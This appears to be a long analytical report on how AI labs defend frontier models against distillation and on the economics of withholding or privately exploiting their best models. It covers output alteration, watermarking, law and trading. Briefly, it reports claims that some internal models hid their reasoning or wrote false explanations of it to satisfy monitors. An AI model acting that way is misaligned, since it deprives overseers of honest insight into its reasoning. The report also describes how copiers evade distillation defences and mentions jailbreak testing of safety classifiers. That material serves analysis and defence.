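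The method assumes that the lab can already identify copiers, because only they receive the altered text. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay altered half of a student model's training examples or fewer, the student did about as well as if they had altered none. The harm became pronounced only at 75%. A lab that can recognise three quarters of a copier's requests could block them instead. Ngo and Chattopadhyay reply that a ban alerts the copier, who opens new accounts, whereas bad data wastes the copier's money. That waste would come mainly from the failed training run, because the outputs are cheap. A copier can avoid most of it by checking a small sample first, or can undo the damage by having a capable model rewrite the text before training. An honest customer whom the lab mistakes for a copier would get worse explanations without knowing why.

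### How well do altered outputs work?

In *DistillGuard*, published in March 2026, Jiang compared several simpler defences under the same conditions. The teacher was Qwen3-14B and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both from Alibaba. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts (3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 general requests). Jiang then altered the saved answers in nine ways and trained a separate student on each version. Three versions were reworded at different strengths, three had wrong answers in 5, 15 or 30% of responses, two had responses cut off at 512 or 1,024 tokens, and one had the reasoning removed. Each student took three tests, on mathematics, programming and conversation.

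The main measure divides a student's score by that of a student trained on unaltered answers, so 1 means no protection. Nine defences were each tested in three ways, giving 27 results. Only removing the reasoning gave much protection, and only in mathematics, where it reduced the ratio to 0.463. The other 26 results lay between 0.930 and 1.026. Jiang also measured how much each defence lowered the teacher's own scores, which shows how much worse the service becomes for honest customers. The table gives some of the mathematics results.

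| Defence | Drop in the teacher's score | Drop in the student's score |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest rewording | 7.9% | None (a rise of 2.4%) |
| Wrong answers in 30% of responses | 23.5% | 1.8% |
| Responses cut off at 512 tokens | 13.0% | 5.0% |
| Reasoning removed | 83.9% | 53.7% |

Each of these defences harmed customers more than copiers. The figure for removing the reasoning probably overstates the harm to customers, because a commercial lab can let its model finish reasoning, then hide the reasoning without changing the answer. But even this defence did not protect programming, where the student's score rose slightly. Jiang suggests that code already contains the reasoning behind it. This is a problem for a lab selling a model that does AI research, because working code is a large part of what its customers would be buying.

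Jiang's experiment used only one pair of small models from the same family, and copying may be easier within a family than between families. The student was already capable, and the measure doesn't subtract what it could do beforehand, so some defences may look useless partly because there was little learning to prevent. On the other hand, the copier sent each prompt once and trained on whatever came back. Real copiers can throw out wrong answers, which is especially easy for code because they can run it.

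Libon and colleagues argued in June that researchers across the field call defences effective without specifying what the copier can do. They propose stating how many requests the copier can send, how many different prompts it has, and what the API lets customers send and see. They then retested antidistillation sampling with the original models and data, at settings where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy. Simple cleaning of the collected text raised the student's score well above the published figure. With twice as many requests as prompts, the student recovered almost completely at the three mildest settings. One additional API feature, which some providers offer but Anthropic has removed from its newer models, nearly cancelled the defence at all settings.

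Their best argument is that if a defence makes a model less reliable, honest customers will ask again when they get a wrong answer, so it makes no sense to assume that a copier will ask only once. A stronger defence causes more repeat requests from everyone, which should also make the copier's repeats harder to spot. Allouah and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a student model that gave more weight to the most useful examples.

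Labs nevertheless use some defences of this type. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, which showed that Anthropic could add descriptions of fake tools to requests and summarise the model's reasoning between steps. Such measures may stop careless copiers, but a rival lab with a strong model can clean up text and check answers, so altered outputs would probably delay it only slightly.

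### Marking outputs

A lab that can't prevent copying may still be able to prove that it happened. Ma and colleagues also tested a method for this, in which the lab invents a secret association between two phrases and inserts it into 10% of the reasoning traces. A student model trained on those traces learns the association. The lab can later ask a suspect model about the first phrase and see whether it answers with the second.

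With 20 questions, this method identified at least 99% of copies for all three student models tested, and wrongly flagged models that hadn't trained on the marked text in at most 2% of trials. With five questions, it still identified nearly all copies of two students but only 55% of the third. An older technique, which slightly favours certain words throughout the text, left no detectable trace in two of the three students. When the researchers tried to clean the new marks out of the training data, the students became less accurate and the marks remained.

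Honest customers would see an irrelevant statement in one trace out of ten, or none at all if the lab hides its traces, though then copiers wouldn't see the marks either. A mark shows that a model was trained on the lab's text, but not that its developer collected the text on purpose. DeepSeek has already said that OpenAI's answers were on the web pages it used for training. And the lab can test only a model that it can question, so a rival that copied an AI researcher and used the copy only for its own research could avoid the test.

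### Copiers can change supplier

The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* (December 2026) cites people with direct knowledge of the matter, who described Chinese developers rushing to extract capabilities from the latest Gemini models after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) adds that Google was banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures. According to Faisal, Google had noticed a sharp rise in unusual demand, but the copiers had so far gained little. Google hasn't commented, and nobody has publicly named the companies involved.

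If this account is right, it is the best outside evidence that the defences work, because copiers wouldn't have moved to other models if Claude and GPT were still as easy to copy. It also shows that one lab can achieve little alone. If a lab protects its model perfectly but a competitor two months behind sells one that is easy to copy, followers can copy the competitor's model, and the first lab has protected only its two-month lead. For this reason, Anthropic has urged other developers to build similar defences. They may not want to, because defences cost money and turn away paying customers, and a lab that is behind has less to protect.

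A lab can protect a breakthrough more easily while no other lab has it, because copiers can't get it elsewhere and the lab's own defences determine how much leaks. The advantage ends when a second lab develops the same capability and sells access to it with weaker protection.

### What the law can do

A lab can sue a copier for breaking its terms of service, but a lawsuit is more useful against an American competitor than a Chinese one. The American company has assets in the United States, and a court can order it to hand over its training records.

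Trade secret law fits the problem poorly. In the United States it protects a company's secrets from being obtained by improper means, but it doesn't count reverse engineering as improper. Answers that a lab sells to anyone who pays are hardly secret. A lab has a stronger case for hidden reasoning traces, particularly if the copier lied to get them. A White House memo concluded that neither the federal trade secret law nor the main law against computer fraud is enough to deal with large-scale distillation, according to 商傳媒's *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

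The same report describes a bill meant to fill the gap, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved without objection by late July. It would create a public list of companies that distil American models without permission. Critics say it relies too heavily on whether a company broke a lab's terms of service. Labs can rewrite these private contracts at any time, so they would partly decide whom the government punishes. The critics would prefer a definition that requires both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, with a public summary of the evidence in each case.

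The bill hadn't become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still calling on the government to pass it and to put Chinese labs on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies it names. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in October that the government had put no company on the list for distillation. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a second, milder bill, which would have NIST, the American standards agency, write guidance on defences. On 20 November, a joint report involving the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended that companies share information about threats and that the government impose costs on illicit extraction.

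China has promised to retaliate if Washington acts. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson who called distillation a common and neutral technique. The threat of retaliation matters to American companies with business in China, though less to Anthropic and OpenAI, which don't offer their models there.

Export rules on computing power may hold copiers back more than any law on distillation. According to Faisal, since 19 November overseas data centres have needed an American licence to provide Chinese companies with large clusters of advanced Nvidia chips. Moonshot has reportedly warned internally that losing this access could stretch the time between its major models from six months to a year or more. A copier needs those chips to train on the outputs it collects, and it can't replace them by opening new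 accounts.

### Selling the right to copy

A lab could also charge for distillation instead of trying to prevent it. It could sell licensed customers full reasoning traces and token probabilities, which make much better training material than ordinary text.

Savani and colleagues note that OpenAI introduced distillation as a service in its API in October 2024. Customers use it to train one of OpenAI's smaller models on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model stays on OpenAI's computers, and the customer pays OpenAI each time it runs. This suits a company that wants cheap answers to one type of question, but not a rival lab that wants a model of its own. No leading lab appears to advertise a licence to build competing models from its outputs, although private agreements may exist.

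Price is the main obstacle to licensing. In the earlier example of a lab with a run rate of $81 billion, a rival that catches up forces the lab to cut prices by 80% on half its sales. If a licence let the rival catch up three months sooner, it would cost the lab $8.1 billion. The lab would have to charge at least that much, and several rivals might catch up if the first licensee resold what it learned. The outputs from Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $4.5 million. A company that can copy for a few million dollars has little reason to pay billions for a licence, even if the licensed material is better.

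Licences make more sense for older models. Once competitors sell something equally good, a lab loses little by letting others train on its previous model, and any fee is extra income. Chinese labs would be the obvious buyers, but American officials who describe distillation as theft are unlikely to let a lab sell those labs a licence.

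## Can a lab sell a weaker model and keep the best one?

A lab can profitably sell a weaker model and withhold its best one as long as the weaker model is about as good as anything its rivals sell. Anthropic kept its strongest model off general sale for nine weeks in the spring of 2026, in a quarter when its revenue more than doubled. But leads are short, so a lab's second-best model can fall behind a competitor's best within months.

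### Three ways to hold back

A lab can train a small model on the outputs of its best one and sell only the small one. Because the lab can see all of its best model's token probabilities, it can use forms of distillation that outsiders can't. The small model is cheaper to run, so the lab can serve more customers on the same machines, and many of them don't need the larger one. Rivals can collect only the small model's outputs, but those can still reveal a lot. DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight model, trained on R1's outputs, came close to R1 in mathematics, so a lab that sold a similar model would expose most of its best model's mathematical ability. The lab could try to leave AI research out of the small model's training, but research draws on the same programming and reasoning skills that customers pay for.

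A lab can also use its best model internally for some months before selling it. The lab loses those months of sales, which came to about $15 billion over half a year in the earlier example. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) points out that leading models lose value within months as newer ones appear, so the lab may also get a lower price by selling later. Once the model is on sale, rivals can learn as much from it as from any other, but by then the lab should have something better.

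The lab can also sell its best model only to customers it chooses, at a high price, and sell a weaker one to everyone else. Rivals hear that the best model exists and roughly how good it is, but they can't open thousands of fake accounts to query it. The lab has to trust its customers not to pass on the model's outputs.

### Delays before 2026

The best-known delays are now history, and they are weaker evidence of deliberate withholding than they first appear.

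| Model | Start of the delay | Public release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | OpenAI had Q*, the work that led to o1, by November 2023 | September 2024 | About 10 months |

Buck and Anders count GPT-4's seven-month delay from the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI still had to test the model and train it to follow instructions before selling it, so much of the delay was preparation. Stix and colleagues report six months of in-house use, which is consistent with the seven-month count because the two may start at slightly different points.

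The ten-month figure for o1 has a similar weakness. It counts from when Q* is known to have existed, and Q* was an early result. OpenAI kept the method to itself for at least ten months, but it had a sellable model for only part of that time.

The third case is Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model that Anthropic never sold. *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024) reported that Anthropic finished training the model, found that it performed well, and used it to write training examples for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to grade Sonnet's answers during reinforcement learning. Sonnet became much better while costing about the same to run, so Anthropic had little reason to sell the more expensive model. On this account, Anthropic held Opus back because of cost, and secrecy was at most a side benefit.

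Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied something close to this the following month. He wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that no larger or more expensive model had played any part in training 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder took this as a denial of the Opus story in *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. But Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and Amodei didn't say which he meant. He wrote that the training took place nine to twelve months earlier, between about January and April 2024, which fits the June model better. Patel and colleagues were writing about the October model, so both statements could be true, and the story remains unconfirmed.

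Leading labs routinely distil their models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*.

Release delays then became shorter. Buck and Anders attribute this to competition, and doubt that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model would not be available to the public. The company offered it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing faults in important software. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, but Anthropic said it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people, an ability that would have been as useful to attackers as to defenders.

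The restriction made the model more desirable. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank on the first list, and within days the board of an Asian bank had called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could get access too, according to The Economist's article *Release tension* (2026). A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it would offer a version of GPT-5.4 with stronger hacking abilities only to vetted users.

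Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to the software company WaveSpeed. That was five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, then the best Claude model on general sale. Anthropic set aside $100 million in free use for the partners, who had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by June. Anthropic also added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare, across more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

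Even at these prices, a programme of this size could replace only a small part of the income from general sales. Suppose each of the 200 organisations spent $10 million a year, enough to rank among Anthropic's 250 or so largest customers. Together they would bring in $2 billion, about 2.5% of the company's October run rate. Anthropic could afford the restriction because it kept selling its Opus models to everyone else.

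Rivals still learned a good deal from Anthropic's published test results and from the high price, which suggested a very large model. Some of the organisations with access were also competitors. Microsoft, which develops its own models, used Mythos Preview to strengthen its code, and Google Cloud offered it to selected customers. These companies have contracts and reputations to protect, so they are much less likely to copy a model than anonymous users are. Anthropic has not reported any attempts to distil Mythos Preview.

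### One model under two names

On 9 June Anthropic launched two products built on the same underlying model. It released Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners, with the restrictions on hacking lifted, and put Claude Fable 5 on sale to everyone. Both cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, 40% of the price of Mythos Preview. The public got access to a model of this class about three months after Anthropic began using one internally.

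Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request. If a request appears to concern hacking, biology or chemistry, or to be part of a distillation campaign, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the customer is told. Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. In tests where nobody tried to get around the classifiers, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks. Testers in a prize programme spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards in general, though Britain's AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial.

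This design lets a lab sell nearly all of its best model and hold back one ability. A lab with a breakthrough in AI research might likewise send research requests to an older, weaker model. Those requests would be much harder to filter than hacking requests, because a request to speed up a training run looks like ordinary programming, and programmers are among Anthropic's best customers. A filter broad enough to stop a rival's researchers would also give many of those customers the weaker model. If the filter were narrow, a rival could get around it by splitting its research into innocent-looking pieces.

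Anthropic soon had to withdraw both models. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a critical commentary, recounts that the American government used export control rules to order Anthropic to suspend access, and that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for users worldwide. The company later restored access. The interruption probably explains why people arguing about Kimi K3 gave two release dates for Fable 5, early June and 1 July. Anthropic has since released two more public versions, the latest being Claude Fable 5.2.

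### Security reasons and commercial effects

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview for security reasons. It wanted defenders to fix their software before attackers had a similar tool, and it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Some independent observers agreed. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) accepted the argument in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

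The Economist described three ways in which a restricted release also helps the lab commercially. It prevents copiers from distilling the model. It lets a lab that is short of compute admit customers only as fast as it has machines for them. And it keeps the model from companies such as Cursor, which sells a coding tool that works with several labs' models, so some of their customers may move to the lab's own tools.

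Anthropic was short of compute that spring and had limited how much customers could use Claude at busy times. Stratechery argues that the main drawback of serving a customer during such a shortage is having to turn another away. It also links the shortage to distillation, arguing that if fewer good open-weight models exist, other companies have less use for compute of their own, and Anthropic can rent it more cheaply.

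A restriction can have these effects even if nobody intended them. Preventing distillation was probably not Anthropic's main purpose, because the company sold the same class of model to the whole world two months later. It waited until it had classifiers for hacking and biology, which fits the security explanation. Compute mattered too, because Anthropic included Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions only until 22 June, planned to charge separately for it after that, and said it would restore the model to subscriptions when capacity allowed.

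Sceptics can still point to the timing. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. A week later it said its safeguards were robust enough. Anthropic may have accepted cruder safeguards than it had wanted, and it admitted that they would catch harmless requests, including most of those about biology and chemistry. Another possible explanation is money. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* asks why the company released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous, and suggests an "economic imperative" as the answer.

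Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said Anthropic's approach was like announcing a bomb and then selling people a bomb shelter for $100 million. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* adds that a company that markets its models through fear makes government restrictions on them more likely. The suspension of Fable 5 suggests this risk is real. A lab that explains a restricted release by describing the model's dangers may find it harder to sell the model later.

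### The models that Anthropic and OpenAI have not released

The employees who spoke to Mills for Axios said that by November 2026 both companies had models far more powerful than the ones on sale, and many doubted that the internal models could be released safely. Some of the strongest models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote false explanations of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

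OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said of internal use, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said that its responsibility also covers training and its own use of models, that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denies that much stronger models exist.

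The report gives no measure of "far more powerful", and a lab always has something better in development than on sale. The account is strongest on the reason for the delay. Before releasing GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI was still turning research into a product. Mills describes existing models that staff hesitate to release because they have been hard to contain or control. Such a delay has no obvious end date, because it depends on solving a safety problem rather than finishing a product.

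### Why months understate the gap

A three-month delay covers more progress when research moves faster. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, measures this speedup with a "progress multiplier", which is the speed of a lab's algorithmic progress with AI help divided by the speed without it. Algorithmic progress means better methods, as opposed to more compute. With a multiplier of 1.5, a lab does in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half.

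The table applies the scenario's multipliers to a model that a lab holds back for three months, assuming each multiplier stays constant throughout.

| Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Algorithmic progress during the delay, at the old speed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 4.5 months |
| January 2027 | 3 | 9 months |
| June 2027 | 10 | 30 months |
| September 2027 | 50 | 12.5 years |

These numbers come from a forecast, and the larger ones overstate the gap in capability. *AI 2027* attributes only about half of normal AI progress to better methods. The other half comes from more compute, which AI researchers can't speed up in the same way, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times as fast. The scenario also assumes diminishing returns, because the easiest discoveries would be used up quickly. Even at five times the normal speed, a three-month delay would hide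 15 months of ordinary progress.

Faster research also makes it easier for a lab to hold back its best model. Suppose two labs start with equally good models, but one makes five months' worth of progress every month while the other makes one. After three months, the first lab has made 15 months of progress and its rival three. The first lab could sell its model from a month earlier, with ten months of progress. Its customers would get a model seven months ahead of the rival's, and the lab would keep the last five months of progress to itself.

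### The release pattern in *AI 2027*

OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leading lab, roughly follows this strategy. Its competitors start three to nine months behind. OpenBrain trains Agent-1, a model especially good at AI research, and uses it internally. When several competitors match its previous public model, Agent-0, in early 2026, OpenBrain releases Agent-1. Late that year, as others seem to be catching up again, it releases Agent-1-mini, which is ten times cheaper.

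In January 2027 OpenBrain stops selling its best models. It keeps Agent-2 in-house, citing the model's dangers, though it mainly wants to concentrate on its own research. It also keeps Agent-3, which writes code better than any human. In July its American competitors release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain waits until then to sell Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper, but still far better than anything else on the market. By September it has Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, which it doesn't sell.

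In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain releases a model when a competitor threatens its sales, and chooses one just good enough to regain the lead. Chinese spies still steal Agent-2's weights in February 2027, even though OpenBrain hasn't released it.

Some of the AI 2027 scenario has happened. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, citing its dangers, then sold a cheaper model of the same class. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026, and Anthropic took in nearly that much in nine months. But Anthropic released almost all of its new model to the public after nine weeks, whereas OpenBrain held its best models for half a year and then sold a smaller one. OpenBrain could wait that long because its competitors took about six months to come close.

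### Does a weaker model still pay?

The closest thing to a test came in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic kept Mythos-class models off general sale for most of the second quarter. Its revenue still grew much faster that quarter than in the third, when anyone could buy Fable 5. Other things changed too, including the size of the business, but the comparison suggests that customers care whether the models they can buy are better than competitors' and don't much care whether the lab has a better one in-house. Anthropic's Opus models were competitive in the spring, though in Mowshowitz's view they no longer were by the third quarter.

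The shortage of compute also meant that Anthropic lost little revenue by restricting Mythos Preview. The model's price was five times that of Opus. If it also cost five times as much to run, each token it produced for a customer displaced about five Opus tokens that would have sold for the same total. Anthropic would have earned roughly as much from its machines either way. A lab with idle machines would lose more by restricting its best model.

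A second-best model can also be a very good product. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Claude Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. Anthropic later claimed that Opus 5.5 outperformed Fable 5.1, and Techzine reports that it costs 40% less. So a lab can withhold its largest model and still sell a smaller one that beats the flagship from a few months earlier. But the same kind of progress means that rivals' cheaper models can soon match the flagship it is withholding.

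How far a lab can hold back depends on its lead over its nearest rival. If a lab is six months ahead and sells a model three months behind its own best, it still sells the best model on the market. If it is one month ahead, the same policy puts its product two months behind its rival's, and its most demanding customers have a reason to switch. Anthropic and OpenAI are close enough that neither could hold back for long on its own without some loss.

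Holding back its best model costs a lab less if rivals do the same. Mills's account suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may both be holding back for safety reasons, in which case customers can't get a much better model by switching between them. But competition from other developers limits how much the two can hold back. The best open-weight models trail by roughly four to six months, so if both labs sold models that far behind, customers could download equally good ones for free. Google would also have to hold back. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* forecasts as many as five to seven labs near the top, and any of them could win customers by selling its best model.

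Big Technology nevertheless suggests that a lab with a narrow lead might be tempted to keep its best model and use it to build products, though it warns that this would probably destroy the lab's API revenue. Altman rejected the idea in an interview that summer, saying of OpenAI's best AI, "I want to put that in everyone's hands." OpenAI was preparing to sell shares at the time and needed to keep its API customers, so he had good commercial reasons to say this.

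## Can a lab earn money from a model without selling access to it?

A lab can earn money from a model that no outsider can use, but probably not enough yet to pay for a leading lab's compute. It could use the model to cut its own costs, trade in financial markets, write software to sell, make discoveries to license, or develop drugs. Of these, cutting costs pays off the soonest and reveals the least. Trading might bring in several billion dollars a year, but Anthropic owes its suppliers about $70.7 billion for the twelve months from October 2026.

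| Route | How soon it pays | What it could pay | What else the lab needs | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting its own costs | Weeks or months | About $700 million a year for each 1% saved on $70.7 billion of compute | A large computing bill | Almost nothing |
| Trading | Months to a few years | Hundreds of millions to several billion dollars a year | Capital, market data, experienced traders | Unusual profits and some holdings |
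| Software products | One to several years | Tens of billions a year at best | Customers, sales and support staff | The finished software |
| Licensing discoveries | One to several years | Tens of millions at signing, sometimes billions later | Patents and partners | The discovery itself |
| Drug discovery | About ten years | Tens of billions a year for a rare success | Laboratories, clinical trials, regulators' approval | The drug and its trial results |

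These amounts are rough, and the largest ones assume great success.

### The Chamberlens' forceps

The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London, grew rich by keeping obstetric forceps secret for more than a century. They used the instrument from about 1600 to deliver living children when labour had stalled. To hide it, they reportedly carried it in a large gilded box, sent the relatives out of the room and blindfolded the mother. Their patients included queens. But a Chamberlen had to attend every forceps delivery. England had roughly 150,000 births a year, so a surgeon who attended one every day would have reached about 0.25% of them.

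In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen tried to sell his family's secret, the obstetric forceps, in Paris. The obstetrician François Mauriceau asked him to demonstrate them on a woman with a severely deformed pelvis. Chamberlen worked for three hours and failed, the woman died, and he went home without a sale. He faced Arrow's paradox, because he could not let a buyer examine the forceps without giving the secret away. The design became public in the 1730s, and practitioners across Europe then used it to treat far more women than one family could.

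The Chamberlens had to attend births themselves to keep their forceps secret, but a lab can run thousands of copies of its model. Its earnings are still limited by whatever else the work requires, such as computers, patients for a clinical trial, or a market big enough to absorb its trades. Customers who buy access bring many of these things themselves. The owner of a shopping centre rents out the shops for a similar reason, because the tenants already know how to sell shoes and coffee.

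### Cutting the lab's own costs

A lab already has everything it needs to save money on its own computing. The best real example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, runs and automatically scores each new version, and builds on the best ones.

Google used AlphaEvolve to improve how it assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have room for more work, and a better assignment leaves less of this capacity unused. Google said the new method recovered an average of 0.7% of its computing capacity worldwide, and had been running for more than a year when it announced AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve also made one of the calculations in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Google therefore benefited from the system before its competitors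 heard of it, and began offering it to selected cloud customers only in December 2025.

Cutting 0.7% from Anthropic's $70.7 billion would save about $495 million a year, and cutting 10% would save $7.1 billion. A model good at AI research should be well suited to finding such savings, because computer programs are quick to test and the lab can measure the savings directly.

However, better software would free machines without lowering Anthropic's bills, because the company can't cancel most of its large contracts. To benefit, it would have to use those machines for research or to serve more customers. A lab that hides its best model could use the software to run an older model more cheaply, then lower the price and sell more of it. Rivals might notice the lower price, but they couldn't see the software that made it possible.

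### How much could trading earn?

The essay *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* argues that labs will keep models in-house and use them to make money. Its main example is trading, an industry whose net revenue it puts at about $200 billion a year. It also mentions rumours that Safe Superintelligence trades with its own models, but offers no evidence, and no lab has publicly confirmed doing this.

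Traders have an edge if they predict prices slightly better than the market. Suppose a lab's model finds shares that will gain an average of 0.5% before the lab sells them. The lab would make $5,000 on $1 million of shares, but it couldn't make $50 million on $10 billion, because buying that many would push up the price it pays.

This effect is called price impact, and it grows roughly with the square root of the amount traded, even when a trader splits a large order into many small ones. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), a study of orders on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, describes this relationship as one of the most robust regularities researchers have found in markets in 30 years. Researchers still disagree about its cause, according to *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025).

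If a lab trades an amount Q with an edge a, in a market where total daily trading is V, its profit is:

profit = Q(a − c√(Q/V))

Here c sets the strength of the price impact. A larger trade earns the edge on more money but also makes every share more expensive. Profit peaks when the impact has used up exactly two thirds of the edge, which gives:

Q = V(2a/3c)²

maximum profit = 4Va³/27c²

The table uses $500 billion for V, 0.02 for c and 252 trading days a year. The value of V is in line with a day's trading in American shares, though recent volumes have often been higher.

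| Edge | Best amount to trade each day | Profit per day | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $2.2 billion | $1.5 million | $370 million |
| 0.5% | $13.9 billion | $23 million | $5.8 billion |
| 1% | $55.6 billion | $185 million | $47 billion |

In the formula, profit is proportional to the cube of the edge, so halving the edge cuts the profit by seven eighths. The profit from an edge of 0.5% would cover about 30 days of Anthropic's compute commitments, and the profit from an edge of 0.2% would cover about two. To cover the whole year, the lab would need an edge of about 1.15% on every trading day.

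### Checking the inputs

Researchers usually write c as a share's daily volatility (how much its price typically moves in a day) multiplied by a constant. *The two square root laws of market impact* (2023) gives a constant of order 1, and *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) gives about 0.5 for American shares. If a typical share moves 2% a day, c is between 0.01 and 0.02.

The estimate of c needs two corrections. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) defines impact as the price change between the first and last trade of an order. The lab buys its earlier shares for less, so its average extra cost is only two thirds of that change. It also has to sell the shares later, which costs about as much again if the effect of its buying has faded by then. Together, these raise c by a third, to between 0.013 and 0.027. With an edge of 0.5%, the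 annual profit would then be between $3.3 billion and $13 billion, so $5.8 billion is a reasonable middle estimate.

*Co-impact* (2018), a study of large investors' orders, finds that the square-root law works fairly well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of a day's trading. The best trades for edges of 0.2% and 0.5% are within that range, at 0.4% and 2.8%. The best trade for an edge of 1% is just above it, at about 11%, so the $47 billion in the table is much less reliable.

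The biggest uncertainty is the edge. The formula assumes the lab finds the same edge every day in every kind of share. If the model could predict only a tenth of the market, V would fall to $50 billion and the profit would fall by nine tenths. The formula also leaves out losing streaks, borrowing costs, fees and salaries. If the lab held each day's $13.9 billion of shares for five trading days, it would have about $69 billion invested at any time, nearly as much as Anthropic's compute bill for the year. It could borrow part of that money, but this would make a bad month more dangerous.

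### What happens when rivals find the same edge?

*How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* argues that sharing an edge makes it less valuable in total, as well as dividing what remains. The trading formula can test this. Suppose n firms have the same signal and each chooses its most profitable trade, knowing that the others are doing the same. Their combined trades determine the price impact, and their total profit is:

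total profit = (Va³/c²) × 4n²/(2n + 1)³

The results for an edge of 0.5% are:

| Firms with the same edge | Total profit per year | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.8 billion | $5.8 billion |
| 2 | $5.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 5 | $3.0 billion | $590 million |
| 10 | $1.7 billion | $170 million |

The essay's claim that total profit falls in inverse proportion to the number of firms is slightly overstated. A second firm reduces the total by only 14%, though the decline comes close to the essay's rule when there are many firms. But the first firm loses more than half its profit once another firm finds the same edge. This is a strong reason not to sell a model that can find such an edge, because every trading firm could then buy it.

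A lab's trading income could also disappear as quickly as its lead. *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants* (Mannix, 2026) reported that progress in mathematics had made language models plausible helpers in trading research. Trading firms can buy those models, so a lab would profit only from whatever its secret model could find that the public ones couldn't.

### Medallion and High-Flyer

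A trading secret can be very profitable, but even the Medallion fund's income is small beside a leading lab's bills. Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm, runs the fund almost entirely for its own staff. According to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Medallion returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and made more than $100 billion in trading profits, or a little over $3 billion a year. At that rate, the fund would take about 21 years to earn what Anthropic owes for one year of compute.

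Renaissance keeps Medallion at roughly $10 billion by paying out the gains. This makes sense under the formula, because trading twice the most profitable amount would cut the profit by about two thirds, and trading 2.25 times the most profitable amount would eliminate it. Renaissance sells outsiders shares in larger funds that use other strategies, and those have done much worse. In 2020 Medallion gained 76%, while one of the main outside funds lost about 19%. A lab might similarly keep its best model for itself and sell a weaker one.

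Medallion's edge on each trade is probably far smaller than 0.5%. Robert Mercer, a former head of Renaissance, said the firm was right 50.75% of the time. If every trade gained or lost 1%, its average edge would be 0.015%. Medallion makes up for this with an enormous number of trades, many of them in markets the formula leaves out. A lab would need comparable data and trading systems as well as a clever model.

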